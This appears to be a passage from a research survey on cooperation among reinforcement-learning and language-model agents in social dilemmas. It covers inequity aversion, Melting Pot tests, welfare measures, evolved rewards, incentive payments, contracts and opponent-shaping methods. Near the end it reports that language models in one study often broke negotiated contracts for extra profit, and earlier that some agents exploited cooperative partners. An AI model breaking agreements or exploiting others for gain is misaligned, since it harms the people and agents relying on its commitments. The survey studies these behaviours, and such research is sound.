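It isn't obvious that agents should correct for such differences. Demir and colleagues argue that inequity aversion can encourage defection when some agents earn less for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and therefore gets five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, with the first offender's listed first.

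| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First offender cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First offender defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose both prisoners dislike inequality, with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.5. Their subjective payoffs are then as follows.

| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First offender cooperates | −3.5, −11 | −4, −7 |
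| First offender defects | −4, −16 | −4.5, −12 |

The first offender now does better to cooperate whatever the other does, and the repeat offender does better to defect. With envy, the repeat offender gains 4 instead of 1 by exploiting a cooperator, because exploitation narrows the gap between their sentences from five years to two. The preference for equality therefore makes exploitation stable, and the two offenders serve a total of eight years instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

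Demir and colleagues propose three corrections, the first of which is to compare each agent's result with its own range:

x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Only the social term uses these rescaled values. Mutual cooperation now gives both prisoners 0.67, so there is no inequality. A prisoner who exploits a cooperator gets 1 while the other gets 0. With a guilt weight of 1.5, this gap creates a guilt penalty of 1.5, which is larger than the one year saved by exploiting. Each prisoner therefore does better by cooperating when the other cooperates.

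In longer games, the agents rescale their reward traces by the highest and lowest values reached so far. An agent that has never done better than one apple then has a rescaled value of 1 at its peak, just like an agent that once had ten, so rescaling could hide real deprivation as well as harmless differences.

The second correction gives a stronger social preference to agents whose actions have larger effects. In one version of Harvest, Demir and colleagues multiplied the inequity-aversion weights by 6 for high earners and by 4 for low earners. The designer has to choose these numbers, so they need to know in advance which agents have the advantage.

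The third correction removes the need to know everyone's rewards at every step. When two agents can see each other, they exchange their rescaled traces and their latest information about agents out of view. Agents must still report their own results honestly, which self-reference does not require.

### Tests with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues tested the corrections in Harvest and in Coins, a two-agent game in which each agent has its own colour of coin. In the standard version of Coins, an agent earns 1 point for collecting any coin and loses 2 points when the other agent takes one of its coins. In the unequal version, one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and loses 3 when its coin is taken, while the other earns 0.5 and loses 1. Selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged a return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, but the high earner still often took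 the other's coins. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own.

In Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. As described earlier, envy made the low earners stop moving. But among agents with a target angle of 45°, high and low earners fired their beams about equally often. The high earners still spent more time out of play, which suggests that the low earners were singling them out. Removing a high earner narrowed the earnings gap whether or not that agent had overharvested. With the corrections, high earners no longer spent more time out of play, and the apples lasted longer.

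The agents can also differ in what they can do. In another version of Harvest, five of the ten agents had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion raised returns but widened the gap between the two types of agent, while the corrected version closed it. The experiments compare the original preferences only with versions that include all three corrections, so it is unclear how much each correction contributes.

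Self-reference might solve part of this problem without rescaling. An agent that earns 0.5 points per apple would value everyone's apples at 0.5, so it would not envy an agent that earned more per apple but ate the same number. Self-reference would not help with differences in ability, because an agent with a wider beam can actually get more apples.

### Unfamiliar partners

A group that trains together on a team reward may become so cooperative that its members get little practice dealing with defectors. If a selfish newcomer then joins, they may keep cooperating while it exploits them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent as robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. Adding altruism to an agent's reward does not by itself teach it to do this.

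Melting Pot, the suite that supplied several of the games in earlier sections, tests how agents behave with partners they have never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe three kinds of test:

- In *resident mode*, the agents being tested outnumber the unfamiliar ones.
- In *visitor mode*, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the others' conventions.
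- In *universalisation mode*, copies of a single trained agent fill every place in the game.

The tested agents can practise the game without limit beforehand, but they cannot learn during the test. The score is the average return of the tested agents alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an enlarged version of the suite, keeps the resident and visitor tests.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on 21 games, each agent for up to a billion steps. In all but the zero-sum games, they also trained versions they call prosocial, which received a team reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In a Stag Hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training, but their test scores were closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

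In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. A team reward helped agents learn to provide a public good, but in other games it left them easy to exploit. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the circumstances. However, the unfamiliar partners usually earned more when they met prosocial agents. A designer who cares about everyone in the game would count this as a benefit, but it does not affect the main score.

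Universalisation tests can show that a group relies on a fixed division of labour. Suppose two of five trained agents clean the river and the other three never do. The group may earn a high return in training. But if the test fills every place with copies of one randomly chosen agent, no agent cleans in 60 per cent of cases.

High scores in these tests are not necessarily due to cooperation. *Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 competition to build agents that could cooperate with new partners in unforeseen situations. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested their final entries in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later used the results to estimate what each entry was good at. They modelled its expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each of seven social demands, such as reciprocity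 or following a convention:

expected score = Π_j λ_j

Here λ_j is the entry's ability to meet demand j if the scenario includes that demand. Otherwise, λ_j is a base rate that is the same for all absent demands.

The highest-scoring entries had high base rates, so they did especially well where the scenarios made no such demands. The winning entry was a hand-written policy tuned to each game. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. These estimates are rough, because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly. Still, they are a good reason to look at results for each scenario and not just the average.

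More recent tests put language models into groups of agents that run a different model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The table shows the results when one newcomer joined five residents.

| Newcomer | Residents | Newcomer's payoff | Residents' payoff with newcomer | Residents' payoff among themselves |
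|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.40 | 17.38 | 18.75 |
| Grok 4.20 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.80 | 18.92 | 18.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14.40 | 13.96 | 20.00 |

The GPT newcomer gained at the expense of the Claude residents but not the Gemini residents. The Qwen newcomer lowered every agent's result by about 6 points, including its own, so a newcomer can damage a cooperative group without exploiting it. How well the residents do among themselves doesn't show any of this.

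More varied training may help. Du and colleagues consider exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour a core challenge in preparing them for new partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026) report that self-interested agents learned to cooperate when trained with diverse partners. Such agents adjust to their partners' behaviour, whereas a fixed weight on others' rewards does not.

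### Who gets the rewards

The simplest way to find out whether a high collective return leaves someone with almost nothing is to report the *lowest return*, which is what the poorest agent earns. Mohamed and colleagues also report *Nash welfare*, a kind of geometric mean:

NW = exp( (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + max(R̄ᵢ, 0)) ) − 1

Here R̄ᵢ is agent i's return averaged over many episodes. (In Escape Room, where some returns are negative, they first add 5 to each.) If five agents earn 300 points each, the Nash welfare is 300. If four earn 375 and the fifth earns nothing, the total is the same but the Nash welfare falls to about 114. The equality measure based on the Gini coefficient would still be 0.8, so it is much less sensitive to one agent having nothing.

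Averaging each agent's returns over episodes before comparing them also matters. Two agents that take turns at an unpleasant job have unequal returns in every episode but similar averages, whereas their averages differ if the same agent always does the job.

The next table gives these measures for the groups whose collective returns appeared earlier. The last row shows a control group whose agents received an extra reward based only on their own past rewards.

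| Agents | Clean Up, Nash welfare | Clean Up, lowest return | Commons Harvest, Nash welfare | Commons Harvest, lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 37 | 5 | 30 | 28 |
| Altruism, true rewards | 70 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Altruism, self-referenced, in the policy update | 214 | 83 | 36 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 178 | 96 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, self-referenced, with look-ahead | 270 | 252 | 15 | 0.3 |
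| Control | – | – | 42 | 31 |

Altruists with true rewards had the highest collective return of these groups in both games, but their poorest agent earned almost nothing. In Clean Up, the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. In Commons Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the group's 657 points. Agents with self-referenced inequity aversion had a collective return about 12 per cent lower than that of these altruists in Clean Up, but each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

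Self-reference alone does not explain this fairer division, because altruists that put the same kind of estimates into their reward, rather than into the policy update, also left their poorest agent with nothing in Clean Up. High Nash welfare does not prove cooperation either. In Commons Harvest, the control group had the highest Nash welfare even though its agents ignored one another, and its collective return was only 302, less than half that of the altruists with true rewards.

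The choice of measure also affects which design a researcher selects. Among all of Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up settings, the one with the highest collective return used true rewards, while the one with the highest Nash welfare used self-referenced estimates.

In Escape Room, the highest possible total requires three agents to lose a point each time while two gain 10. The same agents always took the loss, so Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a *standing ledger*, a running record of its own average return and its estimates of everyone else's. An agent that has been ahead over past episodes then receives less reward for further gains, which gives others a chance to take the higher-scoring role.

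With the ledger, a group of five inequity-averse agents earned about 13.1 of the possible 17 points per episode. Its poorest agent gained 1.3 points instead of losing 1, and every agent used the door in at least a quarter of the episodes. The group lost some of its return because the agents didn't coordinate their turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so the chance that exactly three did so was

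10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18

which matches the observed frequency. In a test with altruistic agents, replacing their separate ledgers with one shared record of everyone's true returns made little difference. The agents could already tell who had been paying, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

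## Motivations and incentives that are learned instead of written by hand

Designers wrote almost all the social preferences described so far by hand, choosing a form and then trying different strengths. A search process can do some of this work, as it did in Singh and colleagues' research on optimal rewards for single agents. For groups, researchers have used simulated evolution to shape the agents' motives. Other work has kept the motives selfish but let agents transfer reward to one another or sign binding contracts.

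### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, combined two processes that run at different speeds. Each agent learns a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Over a much longer period, evolution changes a small neural network that computes the agent's intrinsic reward:

u = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

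Here f is a list of decaying traces, one of each player's recent extrinsic reward, starting with the agent's own. Evolution sets all the other parameters, and the agent learns from the sum of its extrinsic reward and u.

Such a network can express several familiar motives. Suppose w₁ gives the agent's own trace a weight of 1 and each of the four others a weight of −1/4, and b₁ is 0. The first term then measures how far the agent is ahead of the others' average, and a negative v₁ penalizes the agent for being ahead, which acts as guilt. If all the weights are positive, the agent values everyone's rewards.

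The researchers trained a population of 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest, in groups of five with the usual fines. They compared three ways of forming the groups and selecting the reward networks:

- With *random matching*, each agent has its own reward network, and the network survives if that agent earns a high return.
- With *assortative matching*, each agent again has its own network, but the program ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank.
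- With a *shared reward network*, the program picks five agents at random and gives them all the same reward network for the episode. The network survives if the group earns a high collective return, while policies still compete on individual return.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | assortative | no better | no better |
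| Individual | random | no better | moderately better |
| Individual | assortative | very high | very high |
| Shared | random | very high | very high |

The groups with a shared network did about as well as the inequity-averse agents whose weights Hughes and colleagues had chosen by hand.

Individual networks fail under random matching because an agent that cleans lowers its own return. Suppose that an agent gives up 10 apples it could have eaten in order to clean, and that its cleaning provides 4 extra apples for each of the five players. A network that makes one agent clean raises the group's total by 5 × 4 − 10 = 10 but changes that agent's own return by 4 − 10 = −6, so selection on individual return eliminates it. If all five agents have the network, each gains 5 × 4 − 10 = 10, and the network spreads. Assortative matching has nearly the same effect, because it gives an agent that cleans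 partners that also clean.

Cooperative motives therefore survive when agents that have them meet partners with similar motives. Hughes and colleagues ensured this by giving guilt to all five agents. Wang and colleagues credit both sharing the network and selecting it by collective return, but they did not test the two separately. Sharing the network is probably the decisive assumption, because when five agents share a network, their average return is the collective return divided by five, so selecting for either one favours the same networks.

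Assortative matching, unlike a shared network, needs a visible sign of cooperativeness, which the designer has to define. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they measured how far an agent's return fell below the group's average. By that measure, an agent would also look cooperative if it was bad at finding apples or had paid many fines.

Agents in this design never receive the collective return as a reward, so they avoid much of the credit-assignment problem that a team reward creates. Instead, evolution favours networks whose immediate rewards lead to good long-run results for the group. These immediate rewards depend on traces of what agents have recently earned. When Wang and colleagues used the agents' predictions of future reward instead, results were worse and less stable, probably because the predictions had to become accurate before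 they could help.

Evolution produced different motives for the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to value one another's rewards. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. The weights on the traces were mostly positive, so evolution does not seem to have reproduced guilt and envy, which would need both positive and negative weights to compare an agent's reward with others'. A network like the one for Harvest could instead reward the group's recent earnings up to some level and penalise them beyond it, which would discourage rapid harvesting.

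The method still assumes that agents know one another's rewards. Its selection criterion also ignores how the group divides its rewards, and equality in Cleanup was unstable and generally lower than in Harvest. Wang and colleagues selected the shared networks only in groups where every agent had the same network, so it is unclear how these agents would fare with a selfish newcomer.

### Paying other agents to cooperate

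Evolution requires a large population and a program that copies its successful members. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a single group of selfish agents. Each agent, called an LIO agent, has an ordinary policy and a separate *incentive function*, a network that sets how much reward to give each of the other agents for its latest action. The recipient adds this incentive to its reward, but incentives do not count towards the collective return.

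An alternative is to make giving a reward to another agent one more action and train it by ordinary reinforcement learning, but the effects of that action are hard to trace back to it. The recipient's behaviour changes only after it has learned from the reward, which usually takes several episodes. By then, nothing in the giver's own reward connects the change to the reward it gave.

A LIO agent instead calculates how its payments affect the others' learning. Training repeats four steps:

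1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its extrinsic rewards and the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how slightly different payments would have changed its own extrinsic return in the second episode, and adjusts its incentive function accordingly.

The calculation in the last step is

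∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ

where ηᵢ stands for the settings of agent i's incentive function, θ̂ⱼ for agent j's policy after its update, and Jᵢ for agent i's extrinsic return. The first factor is the effect of the payment on j's policy, and the second is the effect of j's policy on i's return. The algorithm also subtracts a cost for making payments.

Yang and colleagues worked this out for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. A player loses 1 point by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so it becomes more likely to cooperate when its partner gives it over 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. The partner gains 2 points when the player cooperates, so it keeps raising its reward for cooperation and lowering its reward for defection. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents end up cooperating. Their proof doesn't deduct these rewards from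 the giver's score, but a partner that gave up just over 1 point to gain 2 would still gain overall.

The LIO paper also introduced Escape Room, the lever-and-door game from the previous section. The best possible total reward is 9 when one of two agents must pull the lever, and 8 when two of three must. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or lost points by going to the door. When agents could reward one another only through ordinary actions, some groups succeeded, but results varied greatly between runs.

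In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small maps that both agents could see in full, without the fining beam. One agent in each pair became a cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner for its work. Together they got nearly as many apples as a pair with a central controller, and significantly more than a pair with guilt. By late in training, an apple collector had also begun to reward cleaning shots that missed the waste, probably because its own partner no longer missed.

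The cost of paying was very low in these Cleanup experiments. The maximum payment was 2 points and the cost coefficient was 0.0001, so a full payment counted as a loss of only 0.0002 points when the payer adjusted its incentives. Nearly all of the reward that payers handed out was therefore new. Yang and colleagues found that when the cost was too high, payments fell to zero before the agents could discover what the payments achieved. Agents that had to pay out of their own earnings would face a harder problem.

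Agents can also use payments to exploit others. When a LIO agent played the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, the learner came to cooperate in return for the payments while the LIO agent defected. Their collective return was about −3, worse than the −2 they would have earned if both had cooperated. Recipients in this design cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing their power to pay.

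### When the rewards change

Whether LIO's payments work also depends on the scale of the game's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the largest permitted payment was 3 points. If all the payoffs were four times as large, the dilemma would be the same, but a player would need more than 4 points to cooperate, so no permitted payment could solve it.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) proposes a rule called DRIVE that has no payment limit or weight to set. When an agent's latest result is at least as good as its critic predicted, the agent reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

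Suppose one player keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The exploiter reports its 5 points, and the victim, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The rule swaps their payoffs, leaving the exploiter with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, with 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector.

In general, the exploiter ends up with the victim's average reward. If the two have cooperated for a long time, that average is still about 3, so the first defection leaves the exploiter with almost the same reward as cooperating. The penalty grows only as the exploitation continues. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the rule would respond more to persistent exploitation than to single events.

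They prove that the swap still favours cooperation if a change multiplies everyone's payoffs by the same positive number or adds the same amount to them. They do not prove that agents will learn to cooperate, so they tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and a 12-agent version of Harvest. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE did about as well in Coins and Harvest as MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value.

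The researchers then changed the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training. In one test, the rewards gradually grew to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2 per cent of it. Neither change had much effect on DRIVE. When rewards oscillated and occasionally almost vanished, its cooperation dipped but soon recovered. MATE became much less cooperative in all but one combination of game and reward change, and LIO stayed cooperative only in Coins with four agents.

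DRIVE needs no adjustment, but the designer writes the whole rule in advance. Because it compares only rewards, it has some of the same problems as inequity aversion. An agent that earns more than its neighbours because it is more skilled may have to compensate them as though it had exploited them. DRIVE also depends on honest replies, since a neighbour that understates its average increases its own reward and penalises an agent that may have done nothing wrong.

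### Learning a reward for recovery

Rescaling rewards cannot capture some changes in an environment, such as a sudden drop in a shared resource. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) tried to learn a reward that helps a group recover from such disruptions.

Their method starts with examples of behaviour, which need not be good. The researchers recorded 500 episodes of 1,000 steps in which two agents moved at random around an 8 × 8 version of Harvest with 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, the program removed some of the apples but left at least one. They scored the group's resilience by comparing four measures with their values in an undisturbed episode: how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how unequally the agents ate, and how long they went without food.

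They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values. A group that scores 1 on three measures and 0.25 on the fourth gets 0.57 overall, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary average. A learning algorithm then looked for a reward function R that gave more resilient episodes a higher total reward:

Σ R(s) over the more resilient episode > Σ R(s) over the less resilient one

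The agents learned from R and, in the *hybrid* version, from an additional reward for the apples they ate themselves. They never received the resilience score. The additional reward mattered because some agents trained on R alone preserved the apples but ate very few.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the hybrid agents in 5,000-step episodes with three disruptions. The researchers removed apples, later slowed their regrowth, and finally made one agent move at random for 150 steps. The hybrid agents ate the last apple in only 13.2 per cent of episodes, far less often than the comparison groups, and ate more in total. They scored significantly higher on resilience than selfish PPO agents, but not significantly higher than agents trained with QMIX, a method that trains the agents' value estimates jointly.

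The next experiment used the same process with four agents on a 16 × 16 map, with 400 random episodes to learn the reward. The table shows averages from 50 test episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |
| Selfish PPO | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
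| Hybrid reward | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |

The researchers had set out to improve resilience, but the selfish and hybrid groups did not differ on it by a statistically significant amount. The clearer benefits were that apples lasted longer and agents ate more.

Much of this success came from choices the researchers made by hand. The best reward for two agents was a weighted sum of six features they had written, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. Neural networks that learned from the raw state did worse, perhaps because 500 episodes were too few. The researchers also selected the final reward from 27 versions, using several measures besides resilience. They did not compare it with a hand-written social preference, so the experiments cannot show whether learning the weights was better than choosing them.

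### Binding contracts between selfish agents

Agents can also cooperate without any new motive if they can make binding promises. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents agree to transfer reward to one another under specified conditions. These contracts change the rules of the game but leave the agents' preferences selfish.

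In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract could require a player that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2.5 points. Both would then end up with 2.5, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Reward exchange with s = 0.5 gives the same payoffs, but under the contract no points change hands unless somebody defects. Selfish players have a reason to sign because they can expect 3 points each with the contract and 1 without it.

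In a later version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is best for the group in Markov games where agents see the whole state and can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. This result is stronger than a folk theorem, which guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists alongside the bad ones.

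The intuition is clearest when one agent proposes a contract and the other can only accept or refuse. The proposer must leave its partner at least as well off as it would be without a contract but can keep the rest, so it does best by proposing the contract that maximizes their combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest combined payoff is 6 and the partner would get 1 without a contract, so the proposer can claim almost 5. The proposer's selfishness leads to an efficient but very unequal result.

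A richer set of contracts also makes learning harder, since agents have more to explore. Haupt and colleagues addressed this with a training method inspired by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which they tested in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. The designer still has to decide which contracts the agents can propose. A useful contract for Harvest might charge agents for eating apples with few others nearby, but the designer must first recognise that this behaviour should be charged for.

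Language-model agents can write contracts for themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Each model could propose a contract, and the models voted on which proposal to use. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without contracts and 0.80 with them.

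The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without contracts, this selection lowered the average payoff to 0.02, much as individual selection worked against cooperative motives in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. With contracts, it raised the average to nearly 1. The gains were uneven in the original, evenly mixed population, where Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and GPT-4o only 0.45. The contract procedure also did not guarantee cooperation, because every player rejecting the contract and defecting remained an equilibrium.

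Enforcement matters when agents make contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), language models negotiated supply contracts and then had to carry them out. The models often broke the contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes automatically enforced contracts in a board game where players need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. In one version, a program transfers the promised chips, and a player with too few chips left to keep its promise scores 0 for the game. In another, a separate language model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers a move. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, but somebody has to supply the program or the judging model, and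 the players have to accept its decisions.

### What the designer still chooses

| Method | What the designer no longer sets | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved motivations | The weights in the reward | The measure of success, and who shares a reward network |
| LIO | Whom to pay, and how much | The power to pay, its limit and its cost |
| DRIVE | The size of each transfer | The exchange rule and a way to ensure honest replies |
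| Learned resilience rewards | The weight of each feature | The measures of resilience and the features |
| Contracts | Which agreement to make | The available contracts and their enforcement |

The best method depends partly on who controls the agents. A designer who trains the whole group can give every agent the same evolved motivation or have them all use DRIVE. When agents have different owners, no owner has a reason to accept a motive that lowers their agent's returns, but the agents may accept a contract that benefits them. LIO agents can learn to give rewards to ordinary selfish learners, though this makes exploitation possible.

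Language models can automate more of the search by writing reward functions as code and revising them after each round of training. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) adds measurements of which actions a reward encourages and how it credits cooperation, so the model does not have to infer from the results alone why a reward failed. That work concerns teams with a common goal, but in a social dilemma the designer would also have to decide whether the search should maximise the group's total reward or protect its worst-off member. The two aims can favour different motivations, as they did in the Clean Up experiments by Mohamed and colleagues.

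## Cooperation among selfish agents that adapt to each other

Payments and contracts leave agents selfish but give them a new way to influence one another. The best evidence that designers can do without social preferences comes from selfish agents that have neither. These agents play the ordinary game for their own points, and learn to cooperate because their training accounts for their partners adapting too. Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish players but ordinary learners often fail to reach it.

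### Why independent learners drift into defection

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the same payoffs as the LIO study in the previous section (0, −1, −2 and −3). Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. The players remembered only the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 points per round, almost exactly the −2 that two constant defectors would get.

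The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose an agent is more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, and call the difference in probability d. By cooperating, the partner loses 1 point now and gains an expected 2d points in the next round. Cooperating therefore benefits the partner only if 2γd exceeds 1, which requires d to be above about 0.52. Untrained agents seldom respond this strongly to each other, so both soon learn to defect.

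An agent could change this by making its own cooperation depend more on its partner's, since the partner would then learn to cooperate. But an independent learner updates its policy as though its partner's were fixed, so it ignores this benefit.

This outcome is common but not inevitable. Babes and colleagues used a different algorithm and different payoffs, and their Q-learners learned to cooperate in many runs.

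### Anticipating a partner's next lesson

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the title of their paper. A LOLA agent chooses its policy to do well against the policy its partner will have after one more step of learning. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, agent 1 maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),  where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

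Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which agent 2 would change its policy to raise its own return, and η is the size of its step. Compared with ordinary learning, this adds a term to agent 1's update that is proportional to

(∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first factor is how the partner's policy affects agent 1's return, and the second is how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. LIO agents use a similar product to set their payments, but a LOLA agent influences its partner only through its moves in the game. In the example above, increasing d may bring no immediate benefit, but it pushes the partner's next update towards cooperation, which is worth 2 points per round to the agent.

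Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The table shows an agent's average return per round in a test of different pairings.

| Agent | With an independent learner | With a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever partner it has, so a selfish owner would have a reason to adopt it. The owner would not have the same reason to make the agent altruistic, because an altruist with a selfish partner can end up worse off.

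LOLA requires its partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them based on the partner's behaviour. In Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had the parameters, but only about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* points out. LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

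### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to influence a partner. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the critic predicted, and ordinary actor-critic algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · ( Σ_{k<t} γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ ) · A²ₜ

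The first term, A¹ₜ, is the agent's own advantage from its current action, as in ordinary learning. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage at the same step. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing recently, giving less weight to older steps. The designer sets β, which controls the strength of the added term.

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1 and only the previous step matters. If the partner's last move helped the agent, giving it an advantage of 2, the weight on the partner's current advantage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. If the move harmed the agent, giving it an advantage of −2, the weight is −1.62. The agent can now help or harm its partner. Helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the partner, while harming has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for the partner.

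| Agent's action now | After the partner helped | After the partner harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Help the partner | −1 + 1.62 × 2 = 2.24 | −1 − 1.62 × 2 = −4.24 |
| Harm the partner | 1 − 1.62 × 2 = −2.24 | 1 + 1.62 × 2 = 4.24 |

The algorithm therefore makes the agent more likely to repay good treatment and to retaliate after bad treatment. Without the added term, the algorithm would make the agent more likely to harm its partner after either kind of treatment.

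Duque and colleagues derive this seemingly altruistic rule from the agent's own return. They assume that the partner tends to choose actions with a high value for itself, so an agent can get more help by making helpful actions more valuable to the partner. The update resembles Mohamed and colleagues' update for altruism, which adds a fixed multiple of the others' advantages. Here the multiple changes with how well the agent has done recently and can become negative. It doesn't depend on who caused those results, so an agent that has just had good luck is also more inclined to help.

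The resemblance extends to the information needed, since the program uses the partner's rewards during training to estimate A²ₜ, although the trained agent can act without them. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but the term is also zero at mutual defection, so the method has to steer agents towards cooperation before they settle into defecting.

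In a negotiation game, two agents bid for items they valued differently. Selfish PPO agents bid high for everything and did poorly together. PPO agents trained with a team reward did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by a partner that always bid high.

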